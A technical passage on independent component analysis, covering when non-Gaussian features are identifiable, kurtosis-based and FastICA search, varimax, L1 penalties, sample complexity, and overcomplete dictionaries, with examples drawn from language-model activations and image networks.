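If more than one feature is Gaussian, we can't identify the Gaussian features individually, but we can still identify the others. Suppose m of the n features are Gaussian. By the Darmois-Skitovich theorem, each column of Q that belongs to a non-Gaussian feature still has a single non-zero entry. These entries lie in n − m different rows, and the other columns must be zero in those rows. The remaining m × m block is orthogonal and can be any rotation of the Gaussian features among themselves.

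The directions of the non-Gaussian features are therefore unique. For the Gaussian features, the data determine only the subspace that their directions span. If a layer has 768 dimensions and 768 features, 100 of them Gaussian, the directions of the other 668 are identifiable. The undetermined block has 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 free parameters, compared with 294,528 when only the covariance is known. The theorem still holds with one Gaussian feature because the block is then 1 × 1, which leaves only the feature's sign free.

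This partial result matters in practice because some of the variation in real data may be close to Gaussian. Boscolo, Pan and Roychowdhury (2002), in *Beyond Comon's Identifiability Theorem for Independent Component Analysis*, prove that minimising mutual information, the usual objective of ICA, still extracts every non-Gaussian source when several Gaussian ones are present. Hyvärinen and Oja describe the case in which a few independent components occupy some dimensions and Gaussian noise fills the rest. A search for the most non-Gaussian directions then finds all the components, after which only noise remains. (Noise that also overlaps with the features brings the total number of sources above the number of dimensions, which takes us outside Comon's theorem.)

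### How fourth cumulants locate the features

Comon's theorem guarantees that the right rotation is unique, but not that any particular statistic will find it. Fourth cumulants show how a statistic can. Whiten the data, choose a vector w of length one, and consider the projection y = wᵀx̃. In terms of the features,

y = q₁s₁ + … + qₙsₙ,

where the weights qᵢ satisfy Σ qᵢ² = 1, because whitening has made the mixing matrix orthogonal. Let kᵢ be the excess kurtosis of feature i. Cumulants of independent variables add, and multiplying a variable by q multiplies its fourth cumulant by q⁴. The variance and excess kurtosis of the projection are therefore

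Var(y) = Σ qᵢ² = 1 and kurt(y) = Σ qᵢ⁴ kᵢ.

Excess kurtosis varies with direction even though the variance does not, and if all the kᵢ are positive, it peaks exactly at the features. If we write tᵢ = qᵢ², the tᵢ are non-negative and add up to one, and kurt(y) = Σ kᵢtᵢ² is a strictly convex function of them, so it can have maxima only at the corners, where one tᵢ is 1 and the rest are 0. Every corner is a local maximum, because moving a small weight ε from feature i to another feature changes the kurtosis by about −2kᵢε. There are therefore 2n peaks, one at each feature and one at its negative.

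Take a feature that is active on a share p of inputs and has a Gaussian value with mean zero and variance σ² when active. Its variance is pσ² and its fourth moment is 3pσ⁴, so its excess kurtosis is

3pσ⁴/(pσ²)² − 3 = 3/p − 3.

At p = 0.01, the excess kurtosis is 297. An equal mixture of two such features has qᵢ² = 1/2 for each, so its excess kurtosis is 297/4 + 297/4 = 148.5. The table shows a projection as it rotates from one feature towards another, for three pairs of unit-variance features.

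| Angle from the nearer feature | Variance | Kurtosis, sparse (p = 0.01) | Kurtosis, uniform | Kurtosis, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 297 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 15° | 1 | 259.9 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 30° | 1 | 185.6 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 45° | 1 | 148.5 | −0.6 | 0 |

We can find the sparse pair's features by rotating the projection until its kurtosis stops rising, and the uniform pair's by rotating it until the kurtosis is lowest. The Gaussian pair's kurtosis is zero at every angle, so we can't use it to find the features.

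In the running example, where each feature has an excess kurtosis of 22, the PCA coordinates 0.85 s₁ + 0.53 s₂ and −0.53 s₁ + 0.85 s₂ both have an excess kurtosis of 13.2. The rotation that recovers s₁ and s₂ raises both to 22.

A projection gets closer to Gaussian as it mixes more features, as we would expect from the central limit theorem. An equal mixture of 768 features with p = 0.01 has an excess kurtosis of 297/768, or about 0.39. But a finite mixture of these features is never exactly Gaussian. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that a finite sum of independent variables is Gaussian only if every one of them is, a theorem that Pavan and Miranda present alongside the central limit theorem.

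PCA ranks rare features low, but their high kurtosis makes them stand out. After whitening gives every feature the same variance, a feature with p = 0.0001 has an excess kurtosis of 29,997, about a hundred times that of a feature with p = 0.01. Kurtosis also has a local maximum at the more common feature, but the peak is narrow. As the projection turns from the common feature towards the rare one, the kurtosis falls for only 5.7 degrees and then rises until it reaches the rare feature.

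If some kᵢ are positive and others negative, the absolute value of the kurtosis still peaks at the features, as Hyvärinen and Oja explain. Algorithms such as FastICA search for these peaks or for the peaks of similar measures.

### Third order, fourth order and beyond

The method needs the kurtosis of the features to be non-zero, which is more than Comon's theorem demands. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, give the exact condition for a cumulant of any single order r above two. The r-th cumulants of the whitened data form an array with r indices,

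κ_r(x̃) = Σᵢ κ_r(sᵢ) ãᵢ ⊗ … ⊗ ãᵢ,

where ãᵢ is the i-th column of the whitened mixing matrix and appears r times in each product. This array determines all the columns if and only if at most one of the numbers κ_r(sᵢ) is zero.

At order two, the array is the identity matrix whatever the columns are. From order three upwards, the decomposition into perpendicular directions is unique even when all the coefficients are equal, so features with the same distribution can still be identified.

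Cumulants of a single order can fail to identify features even when the features are non-Gaussian. At an activation frequency of 1/3, features like those in the running example have zero excess kurtosis, and their third cumulant is zero by symmetry. Their sixth cumulant can identify them, because at variance one it is −6 for a single feature and −1.5 for an equal mixture of two. A non-constant, non-Gaussian variable whose cumulants all exist always has a nonzero cumulant of some order above two, because only a Gaussian has cumulants that are all zero beyond some order. If different features have different zero cumulants, we may have to combine several orders.

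Mutual information avoids the choice of an order altogether. Cardoso (2003), in *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis*, shows that under linear transformations it splits into one term for correlation and another for non-Gaussianity. For y = Wx we can write this as

I(y) = C(y) − Σᵢ J(yᵢ) + constant.

C(y) measures how far the covariance matrix of y is from diagonal. The negentropy J(yᵢ) is how much lower the entropy of the coordinate yᵢ is than that of a Gaussian with the same variance, so it is zero only if yᵢ is Gaussian. PCA only makes C(y) zero, while ICA also maximises the total negentropy. In this sense, Comon described ICA as an extension of PCA.

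### Non-Gaussian does not mean sparse

Sparsity is one way of being non-Gaussian, and Comon's theorem applies to any other. Hyvärinen and Oja use two sources that are uniform between −√3 and √3, and so almost never zero. Plotted against each other, they fill a square. Mixing them with a matrix A whose columns are (2, 2) and (3, 1) turns the square into a parallelogram with edges parallel to those columns, so the columns of A are visible in the outline of the data.

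Pavan and Miranda plot 1,000 samples of a similar mixture before and after whitening. Whitening turns the parallelogram back into a square, tilted at some angle, and we can find the sources by rotating the square upright. For two Gaussian sources, the whitened data form a round cloud that looks the same however we rotate it.

Kurtosis is also an imperfect measure of sparsity, because it depends on how strongly a feature varies when it is active as well as on how often it is active. At p = 0.01, excess kurtosis is 95 for a feature that always has the same positive value when active, 97 if the value is equally often positive and negative, and 297 if the value is Gaussian. A Laplace variable, whose distribution has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, has an excess kurtosis of 3. So does a feature that is zero on half of all inputs and Gaussian on the rest, although the Laplace variable is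 practically never exactly zero.

An on/off feature, which equals 1 on a share p of inputs and 0 otherwise, shows that kurtosis can miss a feature that is plainly not Gaussian. Ribot and colleagues give a rule for its cumulants: start with κ₁ = p, and obtain each further cumulant by differentiating the previous one with respect to p and multiplying by p(1 − p). This gives

κ₂ = p(1 − p),

κ₃ = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p),

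κ₄ = p(1 − p)(1 − 6p(1 − p)).

The fourth cumulant is zero when p(1 − p) = 1/6, which happens at p ≈ 0.21 and p ≈ 0.79. If every feature is of this kind with p ≈ 0.21, every projection has zero excess kurtosis, so a search based on kurtosis cannot identify the features, just as it cannot with Gaussian data.

At p ≈ 0.21, where the excess kurtosis is zero, the third cumulant can still identify the features. Dividing it by the 3/2 power of the variance gives the skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is. At this p, a single feature has a skewness of √2, or about 1.41, and an equally weighted sum of two such features has a skewness of 1, so the most skewed projections are the features themselves. At p = 1/2, the skewness is zero but the excess kurtosis is −2, so the fourth cumulant can identify the features instead.

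Sparse features always satisfy the theorem's condition on distributions. A variable that is exactly zero with positive probability, however small, cannot be Gaussian, because a Gaussian variable has probability zero of taking any particular value. A network's features may still violate the theorem's other assumptions by being dependent or outnumbering the dimensions.

Features that are only slightly non-Gaussian are hard to identify in practice. If a feature is active with probability p and has Gaussian values when active, its excess kurtosis is 3/p − 3, which falls from 297 at p = 0.01 to 3 at p = 0.5, 0.33 at p = 0.9 and 0.03 at p = 0.99. Features that are active on 99% of inputs are identifiable in theory, but the peaks that mark their directions are so low that estimation error in a realistic sample could easily hide them.

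## How do algorithms find non-Gaussian directions, and how much data do they need?

Most ICA algorithms first whiten the data, then search for the rotation that makes the coordinates least Gaussian. Whitening takes one eigendecomposition and a number of samples proportional to d. The search is harder because its objective has many peaks and because averages of high powers are noisy.

### The FastICA update

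FastICA, the most popular algorithm for the second stage, dates from *A Fast Fixed-Point Algorithm for Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 1997). It starts from a random vector w of length one and repeats two steps on the whitened data x̃ until w stops changing direction:

w⁺ = E[x̃ g(wᵀx̃)] − E[g′(wᵀx̃)] w,

w = w⁺/‖w⁺‖.

Here g is the derivative of a contrast function G, which measures how far the projection y = wᵀx̃ is from Gaussian. At a maximum or minimum of E[G(y)], the gradient E[x̃ g(y)] points along w. Hyvärinen and Oja solve for this w with Newton's method, which normally requires inverting a d × d matrix at every step. They avoid the inversion by treating x̃x̃ᵀ and g′(y) as uncorrelated, which makes the matrix a multiple of the identity, so they only need to divide by a number.

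The simplest version uses kurtosis, with g(y) = y³. The update becomes

w⁺ = E[x̃ y³] − 3w.

The projection is a weighted sum of the features, y = q₁s₁ + … + qₙsₙ. The average of sᵢy³ is kᵢqᵢ³ + 3qᵢ, where kᵢ is the excess kurtosis of feature i. The term −3w cancels the 3qᵢ, so each step replaces the weight qᵢ with kᵢqᵢ³ and then rescales.

The two features of the running example both have an excess kurtosis of 22. If the starting weights are (0.8, 0.6), cubing them gives (0.512, 0.216), multiplying by 22 gives (11.3, 4.75), and rescaling to length one gives (0.92, 0.39).

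| Step | Weights | Angle from the first feature | Excess kurtosis of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.8, 0.6) | 37° | 11.9 |
| 1 | (0.92, 0.39) | 23° | 16.4 |
| 2 | (0.997, 0.075) | 4.3° | 21.8 |
| 3 | (1.000, 0.0004) | 0.02° | 22.0 |

Each FastICA iteration cubes the ratio of the smaller weight to the larger, so the last few degrees of error disappear almost at once. Gradient methods converge more slowly and, unlike FastICA, need a learning rate.

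If the features differ in kurtosis, the search converges to the one with the largest |kᵢ|qᵢ² at the start. With a common feature and a much rarer one, a search that starts outside the common feature's narrow peak therefore ends at the rare one.

We can find the other features by repeating the search while keeping w perpendicular to the directions already found, but errors in the earlier directions carry over to the later ones. Hyvärinen and Oja, in their textbook with Juha Karhunen, also give a symmetric version that updates all the vectors in parallel. After each step, it replaces the matrix W, whose rows are these vectors, with (WWᵀ)^(−1/2)W, which makes the rows perpendicular without favouring any of them.

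### Choosing a contrast function

Kurtosis is very sensitive to outliers. The textbook gives the example of 1,000 values with variance one, including one value equal to 10. That value adds 10⁴/1,000 = 10 to the average fourth power, so the excess kurtosis is at least 7 whatever the other 999 values are.

The two standard replacements are log cosh y and −exp(−y²/2). The first behaves like y²/2 near zero and like |y| − 0.69 far from it, so large values count roughly in proportion to their size. The average of log cosh y is about 0.375 for a Gaussian, and the outlier of 10 adds only 0.009 to it. With log cosh y, the function g in the FastICA update is tanh.

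There is plenty of freedom in this choice. Hyvärinen, in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis*, showed that almost any error function can serve as the basis of a contrast function. According to the textbook, a feature s is a local maximum of E[G(y)] if

E[s g(s) − g′(s)]

is positive, and a local minimum if it is negative. For g(y) = y³ this number is the excess kurtosis. For a Gaussian it is zero whatever g we choose, so no contrast function can single out Gaussian features.

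Different contrast functions miss different non-Gaussian directions. The symmetric features that are active on a third of inputs have zero excess kurtosis, so kurtosis misses them, but with tanh the number above is −0.16, so log cosh can find them.

The contrast function also affects how much the rarest features dominate the search. Two features like those in the running example, with p = 0.01 and p = 0.0001, have excess kurtosis of 97 and 9,997. Their average log cosh is 0.093 and 0.010, both well below the Gaussian's 0.375 and not very different from each other. Fourth powers amplify large values, so kurtosis gives far more weight than log cosh to rare features and to corrupted samples.

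### Cumulant matrices and varimax

Instead of climbing towards one feature at a time, we can estimate fourth cumulants and extract the directions by linear algebra. Choose any d × d matrix M and compute

C(M) = E[(x̃ᵀM x̃) x̃x̃ᵀ] − trace(M) I − M − Mᵀ.

The first term is a covariance matrix in which each sample has the weight x̃ᵀM x̃, and the other terms subtract the value it would have for Gaussian data. For independent features,

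C(M) = Σᵢ kᵢ (ãᵢᵀM ãᵢ) ãᵢãᵢᵀ,

where ãᵢ is the whitened direction of feature i. The features are therefore eigenvectors of C(M), and they are the only ones if the eigenvalues differ. In the running example, an M with 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere gives eigenvalues of 19.8 and 2.2, which identifies both features. M = I gives 22 twice and identifies neither. Auddy and Yuan (2023), in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, draw M at random, which makes the eigenvalues differ even when every feature has the same kurtosis. The older method JADE (joint approximate diagonalisation of eigenmatrices) computes several such matrices and looks for the rotation that brings them all closest to diagonal, much as SOBI does with lagged covariances. The full set of fourth cumulants has d⁴ entries, or 348 billion for d = 768, so JADE suits data with tens of dimensions better than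 language-model activations.

Varimax, the rotation method from factor analysis, is also a fourth-order method. It starts from principal components rescaled to variance one and maximises

Σᵢ [average of yᵢ⁴ − (average of yᵢ²)²]

over all rotations. Rotating whitened data leaves every average square equal to one, so the second term is constant and varimax simply maximises the total kurtosis of the coordinates. Rohe and Zeng prove that, with exact averages, the maximum lies at the true features if these are independent and all have positive excess kurtosis. They also prove that any variable with finite fourth moment that is exactly zero more than 5/6 of the time, but not always, has positive excess kurtosis. Sparse features with an activation frequency below 1/6 therefore qualify automatically.

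Varimax finds the wrong directions if the features have negative kurtosis, because it maximises kurtosis itself and not its absolute value. For two uniform sources, the total kurtosis is −2.4 at the sources and −1.2 at 45 degrees, so varimax chooses the mixture. But it is fast. Rohe and Zeng ran PCA and varimax with 50 components on the 300,000 newspaper articles in about two minutes on a laptop. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (Han and Zhang, 2022) examines when varimax still works as the number of factors grows or their kurtosis shrinks towards zero, but leaves the exact threshold open.

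### Why an L1 penalty is a higher-order criterion

Sparse coding looks like a different approach, since it penalises the absolute values of the coordinates and never mentions independence or cumulants. But the same penalty follows from ICA by maximum likelihood. For a square, noiseless model, Hyvärinen and Oja give the log-likelihood of N samples as

log L = Σₜ Σᵢ log fᵢ(wᵢᵀxₜ) + N log|det W|,

where fᵢ is the density of feature i and wᵢᵀ is the i-th row of W. If we whiten the data first, W is orthogonal, |det W| is 1 and the last term vanishes. Now suppose that every feature has a Laplace distribution with variance one, f(s) = exp(−√2|s|)/√2. Then

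log L = −√2 Σₜ ‖W x̃ₜ‖₁ + constant.

The most likely rotation minimizes the total L1 norm of the coordinates. A penalty on squares could not identify the rotation, because ‖W x̃‖₂² is the same for every rotation W. In the running example, the average L1 norm is 0.40 for the true features, 0.54 for the rescaled PCA coordinates and 0.55 for the true features rotated by 45 degrees. For two Gaussian features, the average is 1.60 at every angle.

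An L1 penalty is therefore a higher-order criterion, and log cosh is a smooth version of that penalty. FastICA with tanh and noiseless sparse coding with d features look for nearly the same rotation. A sparse autoencoder's L1 term uses the same higher-order information, although the autoencoder does not whiten its input or restrict itself to rotations. Fixing its dictionary rows at unit length has a similar role to the log|det W| term in the likelihood formula. Without that term, the formula would be highest at W = 0.

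The features don't have to follow a Laplace distribution, and those in the running example don't. According to Hyvärinen and Oja, it is enough to know whether a feature is more peaked or flatter than a Gaussian, but getting this wrong gives completely wrong results. For example, two uniform sources each have an average absolute value of 0.87, while an equal mixture of them has 0.82, so minimising the L1 norm favours the mixture.

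### How many samples the search needs

The worked iteration used exact averages and started 37 degrees from a feature. In practice, the averages come from a finite sample, and a random starting vector in 768 dimensions is typically about 88 degrees from any given direction. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) works out how many samples an algorithm needs to get away from such a start.

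They use a spiked model, in which the data are Gaussian in every direction except one:

x = S(√β ν v + z).

The vector v is the hidden direction (the spike), z is Gaussian noise with variance one in every direction, ν is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and β sets the signal strength. The matrix S whitens the result, so the covariance is exactly the identity and PCA cannot find v. The experiments use β = 15, which gives the projection onto v an excess kurtosis of −1.76.

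Progress depends on the overlap α = wᵀv, which is about 1/√d at a random start, or 0.036 for d = 768. Near α = 0, the average contrast is a constant plus a multiple of α⁴. At the start, α⁴ is less than two millionths, so the average contrast is almost flat. Ricci and colleagues call the lowest nonzero power of α in this expression the information exponent, which is 4 here.

Ricci and colleagues compare the algorithms with two limits that Auddy and Yuan proved for ICA with d non-Gaussian features. With unlimited computation, the smallest achievable error in the directions is about √(d/N) for N samples, so an error of ε requires about d/ε² samples. For d = 768 and ε = 0.1, that is about 77,000 samples, ignoring constants. However, the method that achieves this rate estimates the kurtosis along as many as 9^d directions, which is infeasible for d = 768.

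The other limit applies to algorithms whose output is a low-degree polynomial of the data, a large class that includes power iteration. These algorithms need about d² samples, up to logarithmic factors. Another kind of algorithm might do better, but for many related problems the best known efficient algorithms belong to this class.

Auddy and Yuan also proved that simply maximising the sample kurtosis fails with far fewer than d² samples, even if we find the global maximum. A rough calculation shows why. If w points along one of the samples, which has length about √d after whitening, that sample's projection is about √d and its fourth power adds about d²/N to the average. With 100,000 samples in 768 dimensions, that one sample raises the kurtosis along w by about 5.9. Peaks like this can be higher than the peaks at real features, and the maximum then ends up nearly perpendicular to every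 feature.

### Why FastICA needs so many

FastICA from a random start needs on the order of d⁴ samples in the spiked model. With exact averages it would need only one step, because the Gaussian directions have no fourth cumulant and the kurtosis update gives w⁺ = kα³v, which points exactly along the spike. But the length of this vector is only on the order of d^(−3/2), while the sampling error in the average has a length of about √(d/N). The error is smaller than the update only when N exceeds about d⁴.

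Ricci and colleagues prove the result for a general class of smooth, even contrast functions. With on the order of d⁴ samples, one step recovers the spike almost perfectly. With between d³ and d⁴ samples, the overlap with the spike after one step shrinks towards zero as d grows. With between d² and d³ samples, the overlap is no larger than at the random start, up to logarithmic factors.

The theorem covers only the first step, so they also ran FastICA for four steps in 50 dimensions, with a new batch of data at each step. With 50² = 2,500 samples per step, the overlap with the spike stayed at its starting level. With 50³·² ≈ 270,000, it rose slowly and erratically. With 50⁴ = 6.25 million, FastICA reliably found the spike within a few steps. Reusing the same batch gave similar results.

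The second term of the update was originally included to speed up convergence, but it is essential. Without it, the kurtosis version would multiply every weight by 3 and add the tiny kα³ to the spike's weight, so w would hardly turn. Ricci and colleagues prove that one step without this term leaves the overlap at about 1/√d, even with infinite data.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train neural networks, does better, needing about d³ samples when it uses one new sample per step. Ricci and colleagues reduce this to about d² by smoothing the contrast function, averaging it over directions w + λz, where z is a random unit vector perpendicular to w. The best λ is d^(1/4), or 5.3 for d = 768, so the averaged directions are about 79 degrees away from w. This brings in information from regions where the contrast function is less flat.

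Smoothing reduces the number of samples needed to order d² only if the contrast function has the same information exponent as the overall objective. In this model, kurtosis meets this condition, but the two robust functions, log cosh y and −exp(−y²/2), have an exponent of 2 and still need order d³ samples with smoothing. Kurtosis is therefore the best of the three here, even though it is the most sensitive to outliers. In general, we would need to know the data's distribution to choose the right function.

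For d = 768, the amount of data needed varies greatly with the power of d. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, so its counts are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Samples | Number for d = 768 | Storage at two bytes per entry | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 768 | 1.2 MB | Exhaustive search |
| d² | 590,000 | 0.9 GB | Smoothed SGD with kurtosis; FastICA with a special starting point |
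| d³ | 453 million | 700 GB | Ordinary online SGD |
| d⁴ | 348 billion | 530 TB | FastICA from a random start |

Auddy and Yuan compute the special starting point from the eigenvectors of C(M) for many random matrices M, using averages that limit the influence of outliers. Random restarts can't replace it because the number needed grows exponentially with d. A more common remedy is to reduce the dimension with PCA first. Keeping 100 principal components lowers d⁴ to 100 million but may discard rare features.

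### What the worst case leaves out

Real data may need far fewer samples than the spiked model, which has a single hidden direction with modest kurtosis. In the rough calculation above, the length of the useful part of the update is proportional to the excess kurtosis k, so the number of samples needed is proportional to 1/k². A sparse feature with p = 0.01 and Gaussian values when active has an excess kurtosis of 297, compared with at most 2 in absolute value for the spike. This would lower the number of samples needed from 348 billion to about 16 million. Having many non-Gaussian features also helps, because the nearest one is closer to a random start. If the initial overlap is three times as large, the useful part of the update is 27 times as long and the number of samples needed falls by a factor of 27², or 729.

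Other omissions make the model too optimistic. It assumes independent samples, but tokens from the same document resemble one another. Auddy and Yuan's limits assume that the kurtosis stays below a fixed bound as d grows, which very rare features may violate. A feature with p = 0.000001 would probably not appear in 590,000 samples, in which case no algorithm could find it.

Finding a non-Gaussian direction in images takes less data than the spiked model predicts. Ricci and colleagues ran FastICA on random patches from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With 2d patches, the objective stayed close to its starting value. With 2d² patches, it improved from the first steps, although the theory for the spiked model would require about d⁴. The true features of photographs are unknown, so this experiment shows that FastICA found a non-Gaussian direction, but not that it recovered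 a feature.

They tested several explanations. Third cumulants cannot be the reason, because the usual contrast functions are symmetric and ignore them. To confirm this, they gave the spike a variable ν equal to −1, 0 or 2 with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which has a third cumulant of 1 and a fourth cumulant of zero. FastICA did not find the spike. Heavy tails alone do not explain it either, since a spike with a Laplace distribution still required about d⁴ samples.

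The most likely explanation is that images are more strongly non-Gaussian. Ricci and colleagues took the average fourth power of the projections onto directions found by FastICA and divided it by the same average for random directions. The ratio is 2 for a Laplace spike and tends to a larger value for images, although the estimates converge slowly as the patches get bigger.

Deep networks also seem to find these directions during ordinary training. ICA on image patches produces Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns that respond to edges at a particular position and angle. Similar filters appear in the first layer of convolutional networks trained to classify images. PCA on the same patches instead gives wave patterns that span the whole patch.

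Ricci and colleagues tracked the first layers of three such networks, AlexNet, DenseNet121 and ResNet18, while training them on ImageNet. They projected image patches onto each filter, rescaled the projections to variance one and averaged the excess kurtosis over the filters. The average started close to zero, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and then levelled off. In AlexNet, the Gabor filters took shape during the same period. This suggests that SGD can find strongly non-Gaussian directions without an explicit ICA objective. The result does not prove that non-Gaussianity drives the learning, because these networks train on labels and edge detectors are useful for classifying images in any case.

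## What changes when there are more features than dimensions?

When there are more features than dimensions, the data can determine the dictionary A without determining the feature values s. With n ≤ d and linearly independent columns, knowing A is enough to compute s. But when n > d, there are non-zero vectors v with Av = 0, so s and s + v produce the same activation vector. Wang and Seigal point out that we can no longer recover the sources s in this case but may still recover the mixing matrix A.

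Even after we have found A, the distributions of the features can also remain undetermined, so whether we can identify them is a third question. *Identifiability, separability, and uniqueness of linear ICA models* (Eriksson and Koivunen, 2004) proves a separate theorem about each of the three questions.

Comon's theorem does not apply when n > d, because its proof relies on whitening the data to make the columns of A perpendicular, which is impossible with more columns than dimensions.

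### Why the directions can still be unique

Suppose x = As, where the features s are independent and no two columns of A are parallel. Then the directions of all the non-Gaussian features are unique, however many features there are. Comon and De Lathauwer (2009) present this theorem, which goes back to Kagan, Linnik and Rao, in *Handbook of Blind Source Separation, Independent Component Analysis and Applications*. The theorem must exclude parallel columns because two features with the same direction are indistinguishable from a single feature equal to their weighted sum.

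The proof again uses the functions ψᵢ(ω) = log E[exp(iωsᵢ)]. Because the features are independent,

log E[exp(iuᵀx)] = ψ₁(a₁ᵀu) + … + ψₙ(aₙᵀu).

Each term depends on u only through its component along one column, so a derivative in any direction perpendicular to that column removes the term. Now suppose that another dictionary B, also with independent features, gives the same distribution of x but has no column parallel to a₁. We can then write ψ₁(a₁ᵀu) as a combination of terms that belong to the other columns of A and to the columns of B. For each of these columns, choose a direction that is perpendicular to it but not to a₁, and differentiate along it. This removes every term on the right and leaves a high derivative of ψ₁ on the left, which must therefore be zero. So ψ₁ is a polynomial, and by the theorem of Marcinkiewicz mentioned earlier, feature 1 is Gaussian. The direction of a non-Gaussian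 feature must therefore appear in every dictionary that fits the data. (This version assumes that the functions are smooth, but the theorem does not.)

The theorem also covers Gaussian noise. We can treat noise that affects all d dimensions as d extra Gaussian features, which increases n but leaves the directions of the non-Gaussian features unique.

Noise can, however, make the features' distributions ambiguous. Comon and De Lathauwer give an example with four non-Gaussian features and two Gaussian noise variables, which we take to have equal variance:

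x₁ = s₁ + s₃ + s₄ + 2b₁ and x₂ = s₂ + s₃ − s₄ + 2b₂.

The four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1) are unique. But we can add the noise to the first two features, making them s₁ + 2b₁ and s₂ + 2b₂, or to the last two, making them s₃ + b₁ + b₂ and s₄ + b₁ − b₂. Either way, the four features are independent and reproduce x exactly.

### The condition when one feature is Gaussian

Two Gaussian features are enough to destroy uniqueness, as in the square case. A single Gaussian feature is harmless in a square dictionary, but it can cause trouble in an overcomplete one. Wang and Seigal found the exact condition. They define A as identifiable if the distribution of As determines it for any independent, non-constant features of which at most one is Gaussian. (Rival dictionaries may not have more features than A, and must have the same number of Gaussian ones.) Suppose that no two columns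 of A are parallel. Then A is identifiable if and only if the only matrices of the form bbᵀ among the linear combinations of

a₁a₁ᵀ, a₂a₂ᵀ, …, aₙaₙᵀ

are those with b parallel to one of the columns.

This condition involves only products of two entries, even though covariance alone cannot solve the problem. This is because a Gaussian feature's cumulants above order two are all zero, so only the covariance carries information about its direction. The covariance is a weighted sum of the matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ, with the features' variances as weights. If bbᵀ is a combination of the same matrices for some other direction b, we can give the Gaussian feature the direction b and compensate by changing how much Gaussian variation the other features contain.

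For example, let A have the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and let b = (1, 2). Then

bbᵀ = −a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ + 2a₃a₃ᵀ,

so A is not identifiable. Wang and Seigal construct two sets of features that show this. Take two exponential variables e₁ and e₂ and two standard Gaussians g₁ and g₂, all independent. With the dictionary A, the features e₁, e₂ − g₁ + g₂ and g₁ + g₂ give x = (e₁ + g₁ + g₂, e₂ + 2g₂). With b in place of the third column, the features e₁ + g₁, e₂ and g₂ give the same x. The trick requires a non-Gaussian feature with a hidden Gaussian part. A feature that is exactly zero on most inputs cannot have one, because adding an independent Gaussian would remove the zeros.

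Wang and Seigal know of no efficient algorithm that checks the condition for a given matrix. But they prove that a dictionary whose directions have no special structure is identifiable if n is at most d(d − 1)/2, and not identifiable if n is greater than d(d − 1)/2 + 1. When n equals d(d − 1)/2 + 1, the answer depends on d. For d = 768, the first limit is 294,528, so such a dictionary with 4,096 features is identifiable. In the plane, any three directions fail the condition, because the three matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ span all the symmetric 2 × 2 matrices.

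### Three equal features in a plane

A particular cumulant may not identify the features even when all of them are non-Gaussian. For example, three independent features could have the same distribution, with variance one, and unit-length directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. A projection at angle φ weights the features by cos φ, cos(φ − 120°) and cos(φ − 240°). The r-th cumulant of the projection is the r-th cumulant of a single feature multiplied by the sum of the r-th powers of these weights.

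| Order r | Sum of powers at a feature (0°) | Sum of powers at 30° | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3/2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | (3/4) cos 3φ |
| 4 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 9/8 |
| 6 | 1.03 | 0.84 | (30 + 3 cos 6φ)/32 |

The covariance matrix is 1.5 times the identity, so PCA cannot single out any direction. The fourth cumulant is also the same in every direction. If each feature has an excess kurtosis of 22, as in the running example, every projection has an excess kurtosis of 11. The data are clearly not Gaussian, but we cannot determine the orientation of the three directions from the covariance and fourth cumulants.

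The third cumulant can determine the features' orientation if they are lopsided, as on/off features usually are. It is highest along the three features and lowest in the opposite directions. For features that take positive and negative values equally often, the third cumulant is zero and we need the sixth. Each feature in the running example has a sixth cumulant of 280, so the projection's sixth cumulant is about 289 along a feature and 236 at 30 degrees from one.

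We can calculate the directions from the sixth cumulants with a nineteenth-century theorem by Sylvester. The cumulants define the polynomial

f(u) = κ₆ Σᵢ (aᵢᵀu)⁶.

As in the proof above, differentiating f once perpendicular to each column reduces it to zero. We do not know the columns, but a third-order derivative operator in the plane has only four coefficients, and we can find them by solving linear equations. The solution, up to scale, is 3∂₁²∂₂ − ∂₂³. Replacing the derivatives with coordinates gives 3u₁²u₂ − u₂³, which is zero exactly on the lines at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. These are the three features' lines, since 60 and 240 degrees lie on the same line. With fourth cumulants, the equations have two independent solutions, and combining them gives the same three lines rotated by any angle.

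This example also shows that searching for the sparsest projection can fail to find a feature. In the running example with two features, the projection with the smallest average absolute value was along a feature. With three features that each equal ±5 on 4% of inputs, that average is 0.39 along a feature and 0.34 perpendicular to one, so the search ends at a projection that ignores one feature and mixes the other two.

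### Why fourth cumulants usually suffice in high dimensions

The plane is an unusually hard case because it provides so few cumulants. In d dimensions there are

d(d + 1)(d + 2)(d + 3)/24

distinct fourth cumulants, which is 5 for d = 2. Each feature contributes d unknowns, its direction and its strength. Three features in the plane therefore have six unknowns, and five equations cannot determine them. In general, Comon and De Lathauwer note that cumulants of one order can determine the dictionary only if n is at most the number of distinct cumulants divided by d.

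| Order | Distinct cumulants, d = 2 | Largest n | Distinct cumulants, d = 768 | Largest n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 76 million | 98,688 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 14.6 billion | 19 million |
| 6 | 7 | 3 | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 3.8 × 10¹¹ |

By this count, the third cumulants cannot determine three arbitrary directions in the plane. They worked above only because we already knew the features were equal and 120 degrees apart.

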